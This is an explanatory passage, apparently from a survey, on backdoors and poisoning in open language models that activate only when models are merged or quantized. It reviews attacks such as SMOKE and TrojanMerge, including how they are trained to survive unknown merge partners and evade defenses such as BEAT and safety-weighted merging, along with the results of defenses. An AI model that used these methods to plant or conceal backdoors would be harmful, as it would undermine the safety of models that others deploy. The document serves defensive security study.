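Security guides cite related but different incidents. In the best known, researchers at Mithril Security altered the open model GPT-J to give false historical facts and uploaded it to Hugging Face as PoisonGPT. SC Media's *Inside an AI supply chain meltdown* reports that the model passed benchmarks and answered normally except on certain prompts. PoisonGPT shows that a tampered model can get past ordinary checks, but its false facts were already in the uploaded model and appeared without a merge.

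OWASP also cites work by HiddenLayer, a security company, on services that merge models or convert them to another file format. In that work, the attacker aimed to use such a service to put malware into other people's models. This attack targets the software that handles the files, and a malware scanner could in principle detect the result.

The lack of recorded cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. Someone whose merged model starts answering dangerous requests would probably blame the merge settings, since clean models also interfere with one another when merged. Many publishers don't name the models theirs came from, which makes it hard to trace a fault back to a planted pair. A backdoor might never be discovered unless its owner used it carelessly.

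Attackers also have easier options. A conventional backdoor needs one upload and no merge, and current scanners often miss it. Attackers benefit from hiding the harm until after a merge mainly when each model is tested carefully beforehand, including with the attacker's own trigger, and few public models are tested that way.

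## What would catch or prevent it?

Testing the merged model catches harm that appears on ordinary inputs, and it takes little effort because there is only one model to test. But it can easily miss a backdoor, because the tester doesn't know the trigger. Researchers have proposed safer ways to merge and ways to repair a bad merge, but they tested the main repair methods only on inherited backdoors.

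### Testing the model that people will run

Zhan and colleagues urge developers to evaluate models in the form they will deploy. For a merge, that means the final file, after any quantization, pruning or fine-tuning. Several of these steps can trigger the behavior planted in their models, so a merge that passes at full precision needs another test at 4 bits. DARE is random, so running the same merge twice can produce two different models, and the tester has to check the exact file that people will use.

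A small test is enough to show that a model has stopped refusing harmful requests. If a model answers a share p of such requests, the chance that it refuses all n in a test is (1 − p)ⁿ. The least harmful of the three main TrojanMerge merges answered 71.9%, so it would refuse five out of five random harmful requests only about 0.2% of the time. The tester also needs to compare this rate with those of the models that were merged.

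Leaks of private data are also easy to find for an owner who knows which records the model was trained on. A test of 50 addresses would miss even the weakest email leak in *Merger-as-a-Stealer*, 12.5%, only about 0.1% of the time. Someone who merges a stranger's model usually has no list of those records. The wording of the request also matters, because the attacker's special instruction in PhiMM recovered four times as many details as an ordinary request.

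Backdoors are much harder to find this way. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* presents SMOKE, an attack that plants a backdoor in one model so that models merged from it stop refusing harmful requests when a prompt contains a secret phrase. The table shows the percentage of 120 harmful requests that each model answered. The ranges cover Task Arithmetic, TIES and DARE merges with one clean model.

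| Base model | Planted model alone, with trigger | Clean merge, no trigger | Planted merge, no trigger | Planted merge, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 2.5 | 8.3–16.7 | 90.8–92.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0 | 0–2.5 | 2.5–4.2 | 85.8–87.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 95.0–95.8 |

A tester who didn't know the phrase would find nothing wrong with the Qwen merge. They could notice a hint of the problem in the Llama merge, which answered 10 to 20 of the requests, compared with 3 for a clean merge.

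Monitoring the merged model during use can help detect triggers. A detector called BEAT combines each incoming prompt with a harmful request and measures how much the model's output changes. A large change suggests that the prompt contains a trigger. In the SMOKE experiments, BEAT did little better than guessing on the planted models before merging, but it worked very well on their merges. The chance that it ranked a triggered prompt as more suspicious than an untriggered one was 50–57% before merging and 94–100% after, where guessing gives 50%.

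BEAT can only recognize a triggered prompt when somebody sends one, so it can't show in advance that a model has no backdoor. It also adds computation to every prompt. SMOKE's training doesn't try to hide the backdoor from BEAT after merging, so an attacker who expected this defense might make the backdoor harder to detect.

### Letting safety data choose the coefficients

Hammoud and colleagues proposed a merging method that includes safety examples in the loss used to set the merging coefficients. The aim is to preserve the models' refusals as well as their skills. This takes more work than plain averaging, because someone has to supply the examples and run many trial merges.

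Li and colleagues tried this method on their TrojanMerge pairs, and the search gave nearly all the weight to one model. They call this a failure of the defense because it didn't produce a balanced and safe merge, but they don't report how harmful the resulting model was. Such a lopsided merge should behave much like the model that dominates it. Alone, none of the six planted models answered more than 29% of harmful requests, whereas their ordinary merges answered 72–85%.

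So the defense probably prevented most of the harm, reducing it by about 43 points or more in every family, but it did so by giving up the merge. The user got the skills of one model instead of two, and that model was less knowledgeable than the original and, in most cases, less safe.

The collapse could still serve as a warning. If safety data drives a coefficient to zero, the models probably don't combine safely. That doesn't prove an attack, since one openly unaligned model could have the same effect.

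An attacker can get around this defense with a trigger. The safety examples don't contain it, so they don't steer the search away from coefficients that activate the backdoor. If a single planted model has no trigger, the search might give it all the weight, because it is harmless at full strength. The user would then have a model that could turn harmful at the next merge or quantization.

### Repairing a backdoored merge

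Three methods try to weaken a backdoor without knowing its trigger. Their designers tested all of them on image classifiers built from CLIP.

Zhu and colleagues train an extra model to counteract the backdoor and then merge it in. Their method, LFPM (linear feature path minimization), works as follows:

1. Take a set of ordinary images (10,000 in their tests) and divide the merged model's features into a part that identifies what is in the picture and a part that doesn't.
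2. Learn a pattern that strongly changes the second part when added to an image but leaves the first part alone. This pattern stands in for the unknown trigger.
3. Fine-tune the pretrained model to classify images correctly despite the pattern. During this training, also correct the predictions made from blends of its features and the backdoored model's features.
4. Merge the new model with the backdoored one, giving each a chosen share.

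Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*, build the defense into the merge. For each task, they compute a small change to the images that imitates a trigger's effect. They then learn two masks over the task vectors. One marks weight changes that make the tasks interfere with each other, and the other marks weight changes that seem related to a backdoor. The method resets the marked weights to their pretrained values. Because the second mask also removes some useful changes, training alternates between the two masks to balance safety against accuracy.

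Pawlak and colleagues defend a merged model by subtracting a backdoor they made themselves. The defender trains a clean model and one with a backdoor activated by a simple trigger, such as a white square, then takes the difference between their weights. Subtracting this difference from the merged model can weaken an attacker's backdoor if the two backdoors change the weights in similar ways. That seems to be partly true of attacks such as BadMerging, which exploit weaknesses in the public base model.

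For the masks in the table below, "before" means the result from the most accurate ordinary merging method in the same test, and the ASR is measured on the tasks whose models had backdoors.

| Repair | Attack | ASR before → after (%) | Accuracy before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFPM | BadMerging | 98.4 → 0.5 | 63.6 → 58.7 |
| LFPM | LoBAM | 86.1 → 3.8 | 58.4 → 54.5 |
| LFPM | An attack adapted to LFPM | 100.0 → 2.4 | 62.7 → 57.1 |
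| Masks | TrojVit in two of six models | 70.8 → 64.5 | 85.9 → 85.2 |
| Masks | TrojVit in four of six models | 44.5 → 34.0 | 86.6 → 85.9 |
| Subtraction | BadMerging, ImageNet100 | 84.0 → 66.8 | 85.9 → 85.5 |
| Subtraction | BadMerging, CIFAR100 | 27.3 → 20.7 | 89.7 → 89.6 |

LFPM removes the most malicious behavior, but it also lowers accuracy. Against BadMerging, the average loss was five points, mostly from two of the six tasks. Accuracy fell from 62% to 46% on satellite photographs and from 43% to 33% on traffic signs. The other four tasks lost three points or less. A developer who needed the model for satellite photographs might prefer to discard the merge.

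The masks reduce accuracy only slightly but leave much of the backdoor in place. Even clean models assigned the attacker's label to 33% of triggered images on the first pair of tasks and 22% on the group of four, so those rates are the realistic targets for a defense. The masks removed about a sixth of the excess over those rates in the first case and about half in the second.

Subtraction is simple, and it worked with little loss of accuracy when Pawlak and colleagues merged one backdoored model with nine clean models for the same task. When Zhu and colleagues tried it on a merge of models for six different tasks, it lowered the attack success rate from 98% to 64% but also lowered accuracy by 21 points. An attacker can also overcome subtraction. Pawlak and colleagues built a stronger attack by combining several backdoors and keeping only the weight changes whose signs agreed. On ImageNet100,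 subtraction lowered that attack's success rate only from 99.99% to 99.83%.

None of these tests used a merge-activated backdoor. Zhu and colleagues cite MergeBackdoor as a threat, but BadMerging and LoBAM, like the attacks in the other two studies, start with a backdoor that already works in one constituent model.

LFPM and the masks may work against merge-activated backdoors, because they examine the merged model, where such a backdoor is as active as an inherited one. Harm that needs two contributions may even be easier to remove. In the two-weight network, the merged model is at (1, 1), and resetting either weight to zero removes all the harm.

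LFPM relies on cross-task linearity, and an attacker can train the constituent models to depart from it. LFPM also shrinks the existing task vectors when it adds its own, which could set off a model that Zhan and colleagues trained to misbehave when its task vector shrinks. Methods that imitate a trigger don't apply directly to TrojanMerge, which has no trigger.

### Merging as a cure for backdoors

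Merging itself can weaken an ordinary backdoor. In *Here's a Free Lunch*, Arora, He and colleagues (2024) recommended averaging a suspicious model with others and reported that this reduced the attack success rate by 75% on average. They tested five kinds of backdoor in language classifiers. Averaging dilutes a backdoor that only one model has but preserves skills that all the models share.

Merging more models can weaken backdoors much more. On a BERT model that classifies film reviews, five backdoors had attack success rates of 82–100%. Averaging each backdoored model with one clean model lowered the rates to 35–66%. Averaging all five with the clean model lowered them to 4–48%, close to the clean model's own 4–41%. Even without the clean model, the five backdoored models mostly cancelled one another's backdoors. This works only if the models don't have the same backdoor.

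Pawlak and colleagues dispute how widely the finding applies, because attackers can build backdoors that survive averaging. Their strongest backdoor still had an attack success rate of 97–100% after the model containing it was merged with nine clean models.

The advice to clean a model by merging it is dangerous when the harmful behavior is merge-activated, because merging is the step that activates it. The SMOKE experiments tested both kinds of backdoor by merging one Llama model containing a planted backdoor with two clean ones. A backdoor adapted from Merge Hijacking had an attack success rate of 48% before merging and 5–25% afterward, while the rate for SMOKE's backdoor rose from 0% to 93–94%.

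### Changing how the merge is done

A cautious user could let one trusted model make up most of the merge. This weakens TrojanMerge, as well as an ordinary backdoor in the other model. It doesn't help against the single planted model from Zhan and colleagues, whose attack was strongest when that model had a small share. The user also loses most of what the other model could contribute. An attacker can prepare for unequal shares by varying them at random during training, as Zhan and colleagues did.

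Adding clean partners is no more reliable. It would probably weaken TrojanMerge, but MergeBackdoor still worked in tests on classifiers, and adding a second clean partner didn't weaken SMOKE either. Each addition may also reduce the skills that every model brings to the merge, because more models have to share the same weights.

SMOKE shows how an attacker can prepare for partners that nobody has chosen yet. At each training step, the attacker generates a random change to the weights to stand in for the unknown partners, adjusts it to make the backdoor as hard as possible to activate, and trains the planted model so that the backdoor activates anyway. The adjustment raised the attack success rate in Llama merges from at most 12.5% to at least 93%. In these tests, it made a much greater difference than the user's choice of partner or merging algorithm.

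Deleting weight changes at random, as DARE does, doesn't reliably stop these attacks, even though the attacker can't know which changes will survive. It weakened TrojanMerge only in some models, and SMOKE's attack success rate was still at least 87% in all three model families. An attacker can prepare for random deletions by testing the attack on them, just as with random coefficients. Deleting many changes can also damage the skills that the user wanted.

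These changes are more useful as extra tests than as protection. A developer could merge the model several times with different coefficients and partners, then check whether any version stops refusing harmful requests. This multiplies the amount of testing and still misses behavior that depends on an unknown trigger.

### Keeping track of sources

Wang and colleagues call for security audits throughout the merging process. A useful audit needs a record of each constituent model, its publisher, its base model, and the exact merging method and coefficients. This record is easy to keep for a new merge but often impossible to reconstruct for an old one, because many publishers don't say which models theirs came from.

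Records help investigators find the cause of a failure, though they don't prevent the first one. An investigator can rebuild the merge without each constituent in turn, keeping the other coefficients the same. If removing either of two models stops the harm, those two probably cause it together. If only one removal stops it, that model is the most likely cause, and testing it alone shows whether the merge inherited the harm from it. A merge of five models needs only five rebuilds. For a backdoor, the investigator also needs the trigger, which a log of the incident might contain.

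*DiffSafeMerge* (2026) notes that existing defenses for merged image generators don't identify which unverified sources contribute to the risk.

A stricter policy is to merge only models from trusted publishers. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* suggests using the official repositories of major technology firms. This would exclude most anonymous attackers, but also most of the community models that make merging attractive. An attacker could respond by taking over a trusted account or publishing good models for a year before the harmful one.

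A user who needs community models could instead accept no more than one from each publisher. This rule would stop a matching set uploaded under one name, but it would also block many honest combinations. An attacker could get around it by opening a second account, although it is harder to persuade people to combine models from two apparently unrelated publishers. The rule has no effect on an attack that needs only one planted model.
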